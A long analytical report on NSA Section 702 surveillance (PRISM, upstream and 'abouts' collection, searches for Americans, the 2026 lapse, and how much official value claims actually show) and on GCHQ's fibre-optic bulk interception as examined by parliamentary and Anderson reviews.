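Upstream collection could take in unrelated messages because one internet transmission can carry several. When someone opens an inbox on the web, the service may send a screenful of messages in one transmission, which the NSA calls a transaction. If any message in a transaction matched the selector, the NSA took the whole transaction. Techdirt's *Privacy And Civil Liberties Board Mostly Unconcerned About PRISM Or Backbone Tapping* (2014), a critical article, quotes an official description of this practice and argues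 that upstream was always more troubling than PRISM. That seems right for the collection of strangers' mail, because a company that hands over one account has no reason to include anyone else's inbox.

The court did not know about the bundles for almost three years after Congress passed Section 702. According to the FISC's October 2011 opinion, the government first disclosed in a letter of 2 May 2011 that it was acquiring whole transactions. Until then, the judges had approved upstream collection each year based on an incomplete account of what it collected.

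The NSA then checked a sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million upstream transactions by hand. emptywheel (2013), a blog on surveillance law, gives the results from the court's opinion. About one in ten of the sampled transactions, 5,081, were bundles. Ten of these contained messages sent entirely within the United States, which the law forbids the NSA to collect on purpose. The court estimated that the 13.25 million transactions included between 996 and 4,965 such bundles. But the NSA could not tell where the people in another 224 of the sampled bundles were. If all of those had contained domestic messages, the estimate would have been about 61,000.

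The FISC ruled that the NSA's handling of the bundles was deficient, and on 30 November 2011 it approved new rules. According to a later FISC opinion, the NSA had to segregate some of the bundles and delete upstream data after two years by default instead of five. If an analyst found a message in a bundle that was to or from an American and did not involve the target, the NSA could use it only to protect against an immediate threat to life.

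Upstream also collected messages *about* a target. Suppose a supplier in Hamburg emails a shipping agent in Dubai, asking the agent to send an invoice to the broker's address. Neither is a target, but the equipment would have collected the email because the selector appears in its text. This could show analysts an associate they had never heard of, but it could also sweep in people who had merely mentioned the address. "Abouts" collection was possible only because the equipment searched passing traffic for selectors, whereas under PRISM a company hands over the communications of a named account.

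The NSA stopped "abouts" collection in 2017. When Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, it prohibited the practice but let the government restart it after notifying Congress or declaring an emergency. The 2024 law removed that option. The government told PCLOB's staff that it has not resumed the practice.

### How much the two programs collect

The best-known volume figures come from the 2011 opinion, in which the court put the NSA's Section 702 collection at more than 250 million internet communications a year, 91 percent of them from PRISM and 9 percent from upstream. Savage (2017), in *Don't cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers*, urged specialists to stop repeating these figures. They are now at least fifteen years old, and the two percentages count different things. PRISM delivers separate messages, while an upstream transaction can contain many, so 9 percent probably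 understated upstream's share of the messages.

The total roughly matches other documents from the time. According to a summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases, a Justice Department filing of September 2011 gave a figure of 140.9 million communications in six months, or about 282 million a year. The NSA had purged 18,446 of these because they were purely domestic.

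No comparable figure for volume has come out since, but ODNI publishes the number of targets each year. It also counts searches for "US persons", a term that covers American companies and associations as well as citizens and permanent residents. The 2022 figures in the table come from PCLOB and the rest come from ODNI.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | – | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
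| FBI search terms for US persons | 119,383 | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA, CIA and counterterrorism centre search terms for US persons | 4,684 | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata alone for US persons | – | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The number of targets grew by 20 percent in 2025, compared with 9 percent in 2024, though ODNI describes the latest rise as in line with earlier increases. The new drug certification may account for part of the jump. The total can also differ from the number of people targeted, because ODNI counts two addresses as two targets until it learns that the same person uses both, and it can count a group as a single target.

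### Storage, searches and masked names

The broker's messages go into an NSA database, and other agencies can see only part of what the NSA collects. The National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses terrorist threats for the whole government, gets only raw messages collected under the terrorism certification, so it would not see the broker's. The FBI gets a target's raw messages only if the target is relevant to a full national security investigation it already has open. About 3 percent of targets, or roughly 10,600, met that condition in 2025.

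Suppose an FBI agent investigating the broker's network wants to search the stored messages for the Ohio manufacturer's name, to learn whether the company understands what its valves are for. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make a result likely, and word the search narrowly. Because the company is a US person, the agent must also write a justification and get approval beforehand. FBI auditors and the Justice Department then check the search. The department found that 98.66 percent of the FBI's searches for US persons in the year after April 2024 followed the rules.

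The FBI's use of such terms fell by 87 percent between 2023 and 2025. Some of the decline must come from an end to careless searching, which had been widespread. But Justice Department officials also suggested that agents are put off by the paperwork, tired of audits, and afraid of being punished for honest mistakes. The department has even heard of agents reading messages by hand to avoid running a search. Nobody has studied how much each reason matters, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole decline as a gain for privacy.

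The published counts are also imperfect. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50, which overstates the number. A filter in one of the FBI's main systems caused undercounting. From 2014, an agent who had run a search could use the filter to show only the messages of a particular participant, and the system did not log this as a new search. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that it should count as a new search. The FBI switched the filter off and later restored it in a form that records each use. PCLOB's staff thought the harm to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already found. They also concluded that it is now impossible to determine how often agents used the original filter.

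If the broker's messages prove useful, the NSA writes a report and sends it to officials who need it. The report would normally call the manufacturer "a named U.S. company", a practice known as masking. A CIA officer who reads it can ask for the name, and a designated NSA official may reveal it if the officer needs it to understand the intelligence. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 identities this way, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure.

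The NSA can also print the name from the start, and it does so more often than it used to. Of the 4,028 reports from 2023 that mentioned a US person, 31 percent named at least one openly. In 2025, it was 49 percent of 4,043 such reports. Warnings to hacked companies could explain some of the increase. The figures include names from Section 702 and from the NSA's other sources, because the agency can't easily separate them.

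People rarely find out that their messages are in the files. Prosecutors must notify a defendant if they intend to use intelligence surveillance as evidence. They gave such notice in 12 cases from 2023 to 2025, none of which involved Section 702.

### The law has lapsed but collection continues

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. On 29 April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to extend it to April 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats, and Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reported that those Republicans wanted changes to the program. The House then failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and Section 702 expired on 12 June.

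Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because the court had approved the latest certifications in March 2026. Approvals last a year, so the program can run until the middle of March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter that relays reporting by *The Intercept*, says that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in the volume collected. Clayton still wanted a quick renewal because he feared that companies might refuse to comply with directives once the law behind them had expired. Because collection has continued, the lapse does not yet show how valuable the program is.

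Most of the dispute is about searches for Americans' messages. More than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, want the law to require a warrant before an official reads an American's messages. They argue that the government would need a warrant to take those messages from the American directly, so it should also need one when it gets them through a foreigner. Opponents reply that the government already holds the messages lawfully, and that agents often search early, to check a tip or find out whether someone is a victim, when they don't have the evidence a judge would want.

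According to ODNI, 3,934 of the FBI's 7,413 search terms in 2025 concerned people who were already the subject or target of an FBI investigation, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned. A warrant would probably be practical in many of the investigations, though some might lack the evidence for one. For the protective searches, the FBI could often ask the person's permission instead. That would not help with a tip about a stranger, which is where the opponents' case is strongest.

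*Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by critics of the program, says that in a ruling the public has not seen, the FISC faulted the FBI, the CIA and the NSA for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging the searches. If that is accurate, the problem went beyond the FBI system that the Justice Department dealt with in 2025, and other agencies' search counts may also be too low. The PCLOB study offers little reassurance because it covers only rules that the court approved up to 2025.

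Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, dates the ruling to 17 March 2026 and says the government missed a 13 September deadline to declassify it. The dates fit the 2024 law, which allows 180 days for declassification review. Macon also claims that the court found a violation of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. An advocacy article is not enough to support that claim while the ruling is secret.

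By late November 2026 Congress had not renewed the law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew it before January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers would meet, because he expected a "very different" law after that. Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, thought a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, and some senators proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. The civil liberties groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that Congress could finish in time.

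## What did PRISM and upstream collection produce?

In June 2013, soon after newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency's surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities around the world. Supporters of the programs repeated the number for months. In October, when Senator Patrick Leahy questioned him at a hearing, Alexander agreed that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. Some of the cases concerned people who had sent money to terrorist groups, not people planning an attack.

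The total also combined Section 702 with a separate program that collected Americans' phone records, so it did not measure either one alone. Among the 54, "helped" could mean that an intercepted email revealed a plot nobody knew about or that it confirmed the phone number of a man the police were already following.

Officials now defend Section 702 mainly with percentages and short accounts of individual successes. This evidence leaves little doubt that the government uses the material constantly, and a few of the accounts describe discoveries that would have been hard to make another way. It is much less clear how much the government would have missed without the material.

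### What the official percentages measure

The agencies published figures for 2025 while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law. Most appear in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *FISA 702 Headlines*, a two-page fact sheet, and in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a longer government guide. The figures for 2024 come from PCLOB.

| Official measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
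| Articles in the President's Daily Brief that contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA | 59% | 63% |
| NSA intelligence reports that contained Section 702 information | 24% | 24% |
| Products in the CIA's daily World Intelligence Review that relied on Section 702 information | – | 62% |
| Topics among the president's intelligence priorities, of those the NSA reported on, that Section 702 information supported | – | 100% |
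| Synthetic-drug disruptions enabled by the CIA that relied "in some way" on Section 702 | – | about 90% |

The President's Daily Brief is a classified summary of intelligence for the president and a few senior officials. The people who write it have little reason to include material they think worthless, so the 63 percent figure is evidence that the collection produced useful intelligence. But an article counts towards that figure if it contains any Section 702 information that the NSA reported, however minor.

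About 24 percent of NSA reports contain Section 702 information. If the writers of the brief picked NSA reports at random, an article that used three would have a 56 percent chance of including at least one with Section 702 information (1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56), and an article that used four would have a 67 percent chance. So if a typical article uses three or four NSA reports, the 63 percent is about what we would expect even if Section 702 reports were no more useful than the rest of the NSA's output. If a typical article uses only one, that figure would mean that the writers strongly prefer Section 702 material. The agencies' figures don't include the number of reports per article, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

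The NSA's own figure of 24 percent is harder to inflate, because a single report probably draws on fewer sources than an article for the president. The figure didn't change between 2024 and 2025, although the number of targets grew by 20 percent. If the NSA wrote about as many reports in both years, it got roughly 17 percent fewer Section 702 reports per target. The added targets may have been less useful, or they may just have been too new to have produced much. But if the NSA wrote more reports overall in 2025, the number of Section 702 reports per target may not have fallen.

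The 100 percent figure is the weakest of these figures. It covers only topics on which the NSA reported, and a topic seems to count even if only one report on it used Section 702 material.

The FBI's figures also leave out some sources. In the second half of fiscal year 2025, Section 702 supplied information for 95 percent of the bureau's "unminimized technical reporting" on cyber threats, 77 percent on Russia, 77 percent on Iran and 53 percent on China, according to PCLOB. Technical reporting presumably means reporting from intercepts and similar sources. If so, it excludes informants, interviews and what hacked companies tell the bureau, and the 95 percent doesn't measure how much of the FBI's overall knowledge about hackers came from Section 702.

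### How the drug figure changed in the telling

The drug figure has appeared in at least three wordings. PCLOB's staff summarise the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as testifying in March 2025 that Section 702 information was "responsible for" 90 percent of the agency's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs. Two pages later they credit it with "providing information supporting" the same 90 percent. In the agencies' fact sheet, the disruptions "relied in some way" on the data. The last two wordings would cover an email that only confirmed the date of a shipment the CIA already knew about, while "responsible for" would require something more, such as an email that gave away the location of a laboratory.

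The claim about the brief has changed in the same direction. The agencies claim that 63 percent of its articles *contained* Section 702 information, but according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the government says that more than 60 percent of the brief *relies* on that information.

Ratcliffe testified about the drug figures in March 2025, before the court approved the final rules for the new drug certification in April. The successes he described must therefore have come from targets the NSA had chosen under the older certifications, such as the one for foreign governments. The share for 2025 as a whole was again about 90 percent. Section 702 was already helping against drug traffickers before Congress extended it to them, so the percentages can't show what the extension added.

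Officials have made larger claims for the new authority. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that favours renewal, relays the agencies' view that the focus on drug trafficking has had a "monumental" and "unparalleled" effect on their ability to identify transnational crime. The claim refers to checks on foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The post adds that the rules for checking individuals have not fundamentally changed, and that too much of the material is secret for outsiders to debate it properly.

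### Why a mention is not a contribution

The valve broker in Istanbul, from the earlier example, can show what all these percentages miss. Suppose the NSA reads in his email that a shipment will leave Hamburg on Tuesday, and German customs officers seize it. The NSA's report counts towards the 24 percent. An article about the enrichment plant in the president's brief mentions the shipment and counts towards the 63 percent. The CIA, which had nominated the broker's address, counts the seizure as a success against weapons proliferation. (Ratcliffe testified that Section 702 was behind 70 percent of those.)

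Now suppose an informant in the shipping office had already told the German officers about Tuesday. The email would then have made no difference, but all the percentages would be the same.

The officials who supply the numbers also campaign for the law. According to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, and the Attorney General wrote jointly in November 2026 in support of an early renewal. The figures may still be accurate, but this campaigning helps explain why the agencies publish the share of successes that used Section 702 and not the share that depended on it.

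### What the data added in particular cases

Individual cases are better evidence than percentages because their descriptions give some idea of what the government knew before it read the messages. The agencies have declassified about a dozen cases since 2023, most of them described in two or three sentences.

The most impressive example is a plot by people inspired by Islamic State to attack a well-known concert in Europe. The description fits the August 2024 plot against Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna, though the agencies don't name it. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, Section 702 information helped its analysts discover the plan, and foreign police then identified, monitored and arrested the plotters. If the information did reveal the plot, it supplied the initial lead, which is the hardest part to replace because police can't follow suspects they have never heard of. But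 the agencies claim only that it "helped", and they don't say whether another service also had a warning.

In another terrorism case, from 2023, the data seems to have been more useful for following a suspect than for finding him. An American had researched specific US infrastructure sites as targets. After the FBI identified him, its agents repeatedly searched stored Section 702 messages for him as his plans developed. PCLOB reports that the searches helped them keep up when he switched communications platforms, and that the FBI stopped him less than a month after first identifying him. The searches could return only messages that a foreign target had sent, received or held, so he or someone discussing him must have been in touch with a person the NSA was already watching. The FBI might also have been able to get an ordinary court order for an American suspect's accounts. The advantage of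 Section 702 was probably speed, which could have been decisive in a case that lasted less than a month.

The FBI used Section 702 information to identify Chinese government efforts to hack a transportation hub in the United States, then alerted the network's operators so that they could limit the intrusions. The word "intrusions" suggests that the hackers had already got in somewhere. A company can sometimes find an intruder in its own records, but it will have more trouble working out who the intruder is and what else they are after. The hackers' communications can reveal both. The public account doesn't include the date of the warning or how long the hackers had been inside, so there is no way to estimate how much damage the warning prevented.

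The main drug case is vaguer. Section 702 information "deepened" the agencies' understanding of an important foreign drug production network and enabled allied governments to seize large quantities of fentanyl. The agencies evidently already knew about the network, so the data may have supplied the details that a seizure needs, such as a route or a date. Without a figure for the amount seized, it's impossible to compare it with the amount that got through.

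In other cases the FBI used the data to warn potential targets. It learned that Iranian hackers were researching a former senior American official, and warned the official. In October 2023 the data allowed it to warn the Defense Department and several host countries of a threat to American bases. The FBI claims only that the data revealed the "extent" of the plots to kidnap or kill people on behalf of foreign governments, which implies that it had learned of the plots some other way.

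Section 702 information also gave American diplomats insight into the circumstances of hostages held abroad before they negotiated the hostages' release, a use outside security in the usual sense. The agencies claim this contributed to the return of several hostages, but don't describe what the diplomats learned or how they used it.

The fact sheet and the privacy board's report are not independent sources for these cases. Both describe the concert plot, the hostages and the captured terrorist leaders almost word for word the same way, and the board's footnotes trace these accounts to a set of "vignettes" that the Director of National Intelligence's office sent in February 2026. Other accounts come from the FBI's website or from FBI letters. The agencies also chose which cases to release, so the list doesn't show how often Section 702 collection produced nothing or misled investigators.

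### What the reviewers concluded

The privacy board has published three reports on Section 702. The first, in 2014, was the first comprehensive public description of the program. By the second, in September 2023, the board had found serious problems in how the FBI searched the data for information about Americans. According to an Associated Press story by Tucker, a "sharply divided" board recommended that the FBI and other agencies get court approval before reading Americans' communications. Three Democratic members formed the majority. The Biden administration opposed the recommendation, arguing that it could slow urgent terrorism and espionage investigations.

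The members seem to have disagreed less about the program's value than about these searches. Current staff cite the 2023 report for the judgement that the country is safer with Section 702 than without it. In that report, the board also singled out as valuable the searches for Americans that check whether foreign hackers have broken into a person's or an organisation's accounts. Such searches are easy to defend because the American may be a victim and would usually benefit from a warning.

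The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, also reviewed the program in 2023. Fox News reported that the board unanimously recommended renewal but criticised the FBI for a "pervasive lack of understanding" of the search rules, complacency and a lack of urgency about complying. According to PBS's *New limits should be placed on FBI use*, one of the board's 13 recommendations was that the FBI should stop using the database to investigate crimes unrelated to national security.

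The advisers' strongest claim about value was that failing to renew the law could be "one of the worst intelligence failures of our time" (Edwards, 2026, *White House Issues Board's Review of FISA Section 702 Intelligence Collection Authority*). Edwards's article is dated July 2026, but it quotes Jake Sullivan as national security adviser and gives 31 December as the law's expiry date, so it describes the 2023 review and not a new one. The claim is a prediction. It has some weight because the advisers could read classified files, but readers without those files have to take their word for it. The White House released the review while it was pressing Congress to renew the law.

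PCLOB's third report, published in April 2026, contains the most recent evidence but has the weakest institutional standing. The full board approved the project in December 2024. In 2025 President Trump pushed out the three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during his first term. The board no longer had a quorum, so the staff published the report under a policy the full board had adopted for such periods in October 2024.

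Critics attacked the report for this reason. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden made a similar criticism. The board's spokesperson replied that the staff still wrote professional reports under rules the board had adopted when it had a quorum.

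The staff had better access than any outside critic. They questioned the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, the Justice Department and others, received a large amount of classified material, and gave Congress a longer secret version of their report. They concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence and referred to operations in which it had provided "unique value". The staff were in a position to check that claim, but the public version gives the agencies' descriptions of the operations without the comparison with other sources that would show the value was unique.

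A full board would probably have agreed with the staff's general judgement of the program, since earlier boards reached the same one. The missing members matter more for the conclusions about searches for Americans. In 2023 the majority wanted a court to approve such searches before an official read the results. In 2026 the staff warned that agents might now be running too few of them, and nobody was left on the board to write a dissent.

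### Comparing PRISM with upstream

Neither the official figures nor the case descriptions separate PRISM from upstream, so the "24 percent" could come almost entirely from PRISM, or upstream could supply a large part of it. PRISM's much larger share of the collected volume in 2011 doesn't settle the question, because upstream may be more valuable than its volume suggests. Upstream can reach targets whose email companies have no American operations. The government may have few other ways to collect their messages, so one upstream message might be more useful than many from PRISM. Upstream may also matter more in hacking cases, since hackers can control a computer they have broken into without using an email account.

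The end of "abouts" collection in 2017 allows a slightly better test of its value. In principle, the NSA lost a way to find unknown associates who only mentioned a target's address in their messages, but the agencies have not published an estimate of how many reports or cases depended on those messages.

The NSA's behaviour is some evidence of the value of "abouts" collection, though. The agency gave up the practice voluntarily, and the government never restarted it in the six years when the law still allowed it to. If the NSA had been missing important threats as a result, it would presumably have tried to bring the practice back. It may also have judged that the intelligence wasn't worth a fight with Congress or the court, but that would still put a limit on how valuable the intelligence was.

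The official percentages support the same conclusion. Section 702 material appeared in 63 percent of the brief's articles eight years after "abouts" collection stopped, so the program doesn't need those messages to stay prominent. It could still have lost a few unusually important leads, which a percentage of articles would not show.

### Why the lapse is not a test

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the NSA is still collecting under the court's approval of March 2026, so the expiry does not show what happens without the program. Companies that refuse to cooperate can still face a court order, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, and KIOS puts the fine at $250,000 a day. A summer without an intelligence disaster is therefore not evidence about Section 702's value, and the lapse would have been a poor explanation for an attack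 if one had happened.

Even the people who worried about the lapse were mostly worried about a gap in companies' cooperation. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told KIOS that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove by voting. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants stronger privacy rules, expected the court to deal quickly with any company that refused.

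A proper test would begin only if Congress let the approvals run out. The government would then generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. It could probably get orders for known terrorists and spies. It would have more trouble getting one for a shipping clerk who handles the broker's bookings without knowing what the valves are for. Under Section 702, the NSA can target that clerk if the clerk's emails probably contain useful intelligence. The government would also need about 960 orders a day to keep all 349,823 of its 2025 targets for a year.

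The agencies would recover some of the lost intelligence by other routes, and what they did not recover would be close to the program's counterfactual value. On 6 June 2026 two senior Republicans, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies start on this comparison by listing the targets on whom the United States might lose intelligence and an alternative way of collecting it for each. They also suggested drafting an executive order to fill any remaining gap.

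The FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply after 2023 while the data itself stayed available. Few people have treated this as a test of the searches' value, but it is a partial one. If most of the earlier searches had been valuable, agents should have begun to miss things. Witnesses told the Justice Department's inspector general that they feared this, but they were relying mainly on anecdotes and conversations with colleagues. It is also possible that most of the abandoned searches were careless ones that would have found nothing. The FBI could find out by sampling cases in which agents decided not to search, running those searches now where the rules allow, and counting how often the results would have changed what the agents did.

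## What did GCHQ get by tapping fibre-optic cables, and how?

By 2016 GCHQ was basing just under half of its intelligence reports on bulk interception, in which it taps whole streams of traffic and then filters and searches them (Anderson 2016, *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*). Anderson, then the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, examined the agency's files while Parliament was debating a new surveillance bill. Like the NSA's upstream equipment, GCHQ looks for addresses that analysts have already chosen, but it also keeps some traffic that matches no known address so that analysts can look for people they haven't yet identified.

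### Why Britain was well placed

Many transatlantic cables come ashore at Bude, in Cornwall, according to a press article that Newscana (2013) reposted. Data travels from North America through Britain to other countries, as Human Rights Watch noted, so an email from Boston to Berlin could cross British territory.

GCHQ seems to have reached much of this traffic through the companies that carry it. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a minister could sign a warrant for the external communications that a named company carried, meaning those with at least one end outside Britain. In December 2014 GCHQ held 18 of these warrants, plus one for interception it carried out itself, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Privacy and Security* (2015). The committee's nine MPs and peers see classified material. The same law kept many details of the warrants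 secret, which may help explain why the public knows so little about the companies' role.

The UK's location gave GCHQ only part of its advantage. Of the links GCHQ could access in 2014, 40 percent entered or left the UK and 60 percent ran entirely overseas. The committee's public report doesn't explain how GCHQ reached the overseas links. Some of the access may have come from allied agencies and some from hacking, since leaked documents describe GCHQ breaking into the Belgian phone company Belgacom. But the percentages count the links GCHQ could have used, and those entering or leaving the UK may still have carried most of what it collected.

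### From the cable to the analyst

Tempora had been running for about 18 months when newspapers revealed it in June 2013, according to ISPreview's *GCHQ UK Caught Snooping on Transatlantic Fibre Optic Connections* (2013). The British government has neither confirmed nor denied most of what Snowden released, so the official accounts describe GCHQ's bulk interception as a whole. Tempora was probably part of that system, because the official accounts fit the leaked one well.

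GCHQ starts by choosing bearers, the individual communication channels within a cable, because it doesn't have the equipment or staff to process all the ones it can reach. It told the committee that one transatlantic cable had eight optical fibres carrying 47 bearers, each able to move 10 gigabits of data per second. To find out which bearers are worth watching, GCHQ surveys them periodically for a few seconds or minutes at a time.

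A system then compares the traffic on the chosen bearers with a list of selectors, keeps the communications that match and discards the rest almost immediately. It has to hold a copy of everything on the bearer for a short time, because a message crosses the internet in small packets that can take different routes, and the equipment needs the accompanying metadata to put them back together. Anderson compares this process to the NSA's collection under Section 702. GCHQ's process needs a bulk warrant only because the equipment briefly copies everyone's traffic to find the target's.

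GCHQ runs a different process, with no close equivalent in PRISM or upstream, on a smaller set of bearers. Rules discard most of the traffic on these bearers and keep the rest, whether or not it involves a known target. The rules are secret, but video is an obvious thing to discard, since by the committee's figures internet users watched about 139,000 hours of YouTube every minute. Computers then search the remaining traffic for combinations of three or four criteria and list the results, much as a web search engine does. Analysts choose which results to open. They can write their own searches but can't browse the stored traffic.

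The valve broker in Istanbul, from the earlier example, shows why an agency would want this. If GCHQ has his email address, the selector process picks out his messages as they pass. If he switches to a new address under a false name, an analyst could search the stored traffic for messages that were sent from Istanbul to one particular town, went through the small email provider he used to favour and mentioned a certain grade of steel. Thousands of people would meet each condition, but perhaps only three would meet all of them, and one of those might be the broker. The details are invented, but Anderson reports that GCHQ uses such searches to find people who may be breaching UN sanctions.

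The *Guardian* reported that GCHQ could store data from the cables for up to 30 days, according to HuffPost UK's *GCHQ Secretly Accessed Fibre-Optic Cables For Phone And Internet Spying*. The agencies have separate limits for content and metadata, but the committee blacked out both numbers. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, who audited the system at the time, checked the storage rules in 2013 and found that GCHQ did not keep unselected content indiscriminately for long periods. However, GCHQ kept some metadata for longer periods that it had yet to justify to him. The agencies accepted all 33 recommendations he made on the subject in 2013 and 2014.

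According to Rappler, the *Guardian* claimed that the NSA as well as GCHQ had access to the material, which included vast quantities of communications between entirely innocent people. This presumably let the NSA reach traffic it could not collect at home.

People in Britain had some extra protection. An email between Leeds and Bristol may travel through a server abroad, so GCHQ could collect it along with the foreign traffic. But to select the content of communications of a person known to be in Britain, analysts needed a minister to sign a separate warrant naming that person.

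### How much GCHQ collected

The leaked documents gave much larger numbers than the official ones. According to Rappler, by 2012 GCHQ was handling 600 million "telephone events" a day, had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables, and could process data from at least 46 of them at a time. EUobserver's *UK spy scheme said to be larger than Prism* put the flow of data at 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) a day.

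The documents, or the journalists who read them, probably used "cable" for what the committee calls a bearer, so the figure of 200 cables likely means 200 bearers. A bearer running at 10 gigabits per second carries 108,000 gigabytes a day, so 200 full bearers would carry 21.6 petabytes, very close to the leaked total. Two hundred whole cables with 47 bearers each would have carried about 1,000 petabytes, or fifty times as much. There were also only 263 submarine cables in the world, according to Reporters Without Borders' *Enemies of the Internet 2014* (2014), and it's hard to believe that GCHQ had tapped three-quarters of them.

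If so, GCHQ had tapped about 0.2 percent of the world's 100,000 bearers and could process about 0.05 percent at once. The 20 petabytes would then be the most the tapped bearers could carry, not what GCHQ kept. Both percentages are far below the "nearly a quarter" of the world's communications that Reporters Without Borders said GCHQ had under surveillance. They are consistent with the committee's statement that GCHQ could access only a small percentage of bearers and used a fraction of those.

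Tempora was still very large compared with the American programs. Going by the FISC's count, PRISM brought in about 230 million communications in all of 2011, while GCHQ was handling 600 million telephone events a day. The figures are not quite comparable, because a telephone event is probably a record that a call or text took place, without its content.

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament described the whole path from the internet to the analyst's screen, but the agencies can ask for deletions, and very few numbers remain in the published text.

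| Step | What the committee published | Leaked figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bearers in the global internet | About 100,000 | – |
| Bearers GCHQ could access | "A small percentage" | More than 200 |
| Bearers it accessed at any one time | "Only a fraction" of those | At least 46 |
| Communications crossing those bearers each day | Billions, exact number deleted | – |
| Communications collected each day | Number deleted | – |
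| Items in the search results shown to analysts | Number deleted | – |
| Items analysts opened each day | Thousands, exact number deleted | – |

The leaked figures come from 2012 and the committee's from 2014, and their placement in the table assumes that the leaked "cables" are bearers.

The number in the last row was deleted from the committee's public report, but one paragraph still has the word "thousand" after the deletion, so analysts presumably opened between a thousand and a million items a day. The committee put the internet's daily traffic at "thousands of billions" of communications, which means analysts opened fewer than one in a million, and possibly far fewer. Most of the steps between total traffic and the items opened can't be worked out from the public version. The Independent's *ISC report* objected that the deletions made it impossible to understand the true scale of the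 intrusion.

The committee concluded that GCHQ's interception was neither "blanket" nor "indiscriminate". This is right in the sense that GCHQ chose which bearers to tap and threw away most of what they carried. But Just Security, a law and policy website, called the claim particularly problematic. The share of bearers tapped is a poor guide to how many people the interception affected, because GCHQ picked those most likely to carry something useful. The committee itself accepted that the number of people affected was "extremely large".

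The share of items opened also falls short as a measure of intrusion because it leaves out what GCHQ learns without opening them. The committee was surprised to learn that the main value of bulk interception to GCHQ lay in information about communications, not in reading them. Some of this information was metadata, and computers extracted the rest from the content. An analyst can use it to map a person's contacts and movements without opening any emails. GCHQ also gathers all the metadata that accompanies the communications it collects with selectors, before it extracts the useful part.

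### How Anderson tested the value

The committee had asked GCHQ for evidence that its methods worked, and GCHQ supplied three examples. The members found them convincing, but the public version replaces everything except the headings with asterisks. When the government brought a new surveillance bill to Parliament in 2016, the opposition wanted a proper review, and the Home Secretary agreed.

Anderson chose a team of three. Bob Nowill was GCHQ's director of technology and engineering until 2005. Gordon Meldrum had run intelligence at the National Crime Agency. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had represented the interests of terrorism suspects in closed hearings, where her job was to challenge the government's secret evidence. The team examined some 60 case studies on four bulk powers, read intelligence reports written at the time and questioned about 85 officials. They also asked for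 internal papers, including any that hurt the agencies' case, and received a large quantity without deletions.

Thirteen of the case studies concerned bulk interception. For nine, the team read the underlying documents and questioned people who knew the operations. For the other four they had only written details, although Anderson already knew two of these from earlier work. As with the Section 702 cases, the agencies chose which cases to present. Anderson wrote that a few success stories were not enough to show how useful a power was overall, so he wanted the internal papers and figures on how much of GCHQ's reporting relied on it.

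Over half of GCHQ's counter-terrorism reports were based on data collected under bulk interception warrants, a slightly higher share than for its reports overall. About 24 percent of NSA reports contain Section 702 information. The gap doesn't mean that bulk interception is twice as useful, because the NSA has many other sources and "based on" may be a stricter test than "contains". Neither share shows how many reports could have used other sources instead.

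Another official figure needs more care. Anderson reports GCHQ's claim that the agencies discovered 95 percent of the cyber-attacks they detected in the first half of 2016 only through metadata from bulk interception. But GCHQ's own statement, which he printed as an annex, credits "bulk data", which could include other bulk powers, and refers to attacks detected "over the last six months". Those six months probably ended before March 2016, because an editing note left in the annex seems to trace the sentence to the government's case for the bill, published on 1 March 2016.

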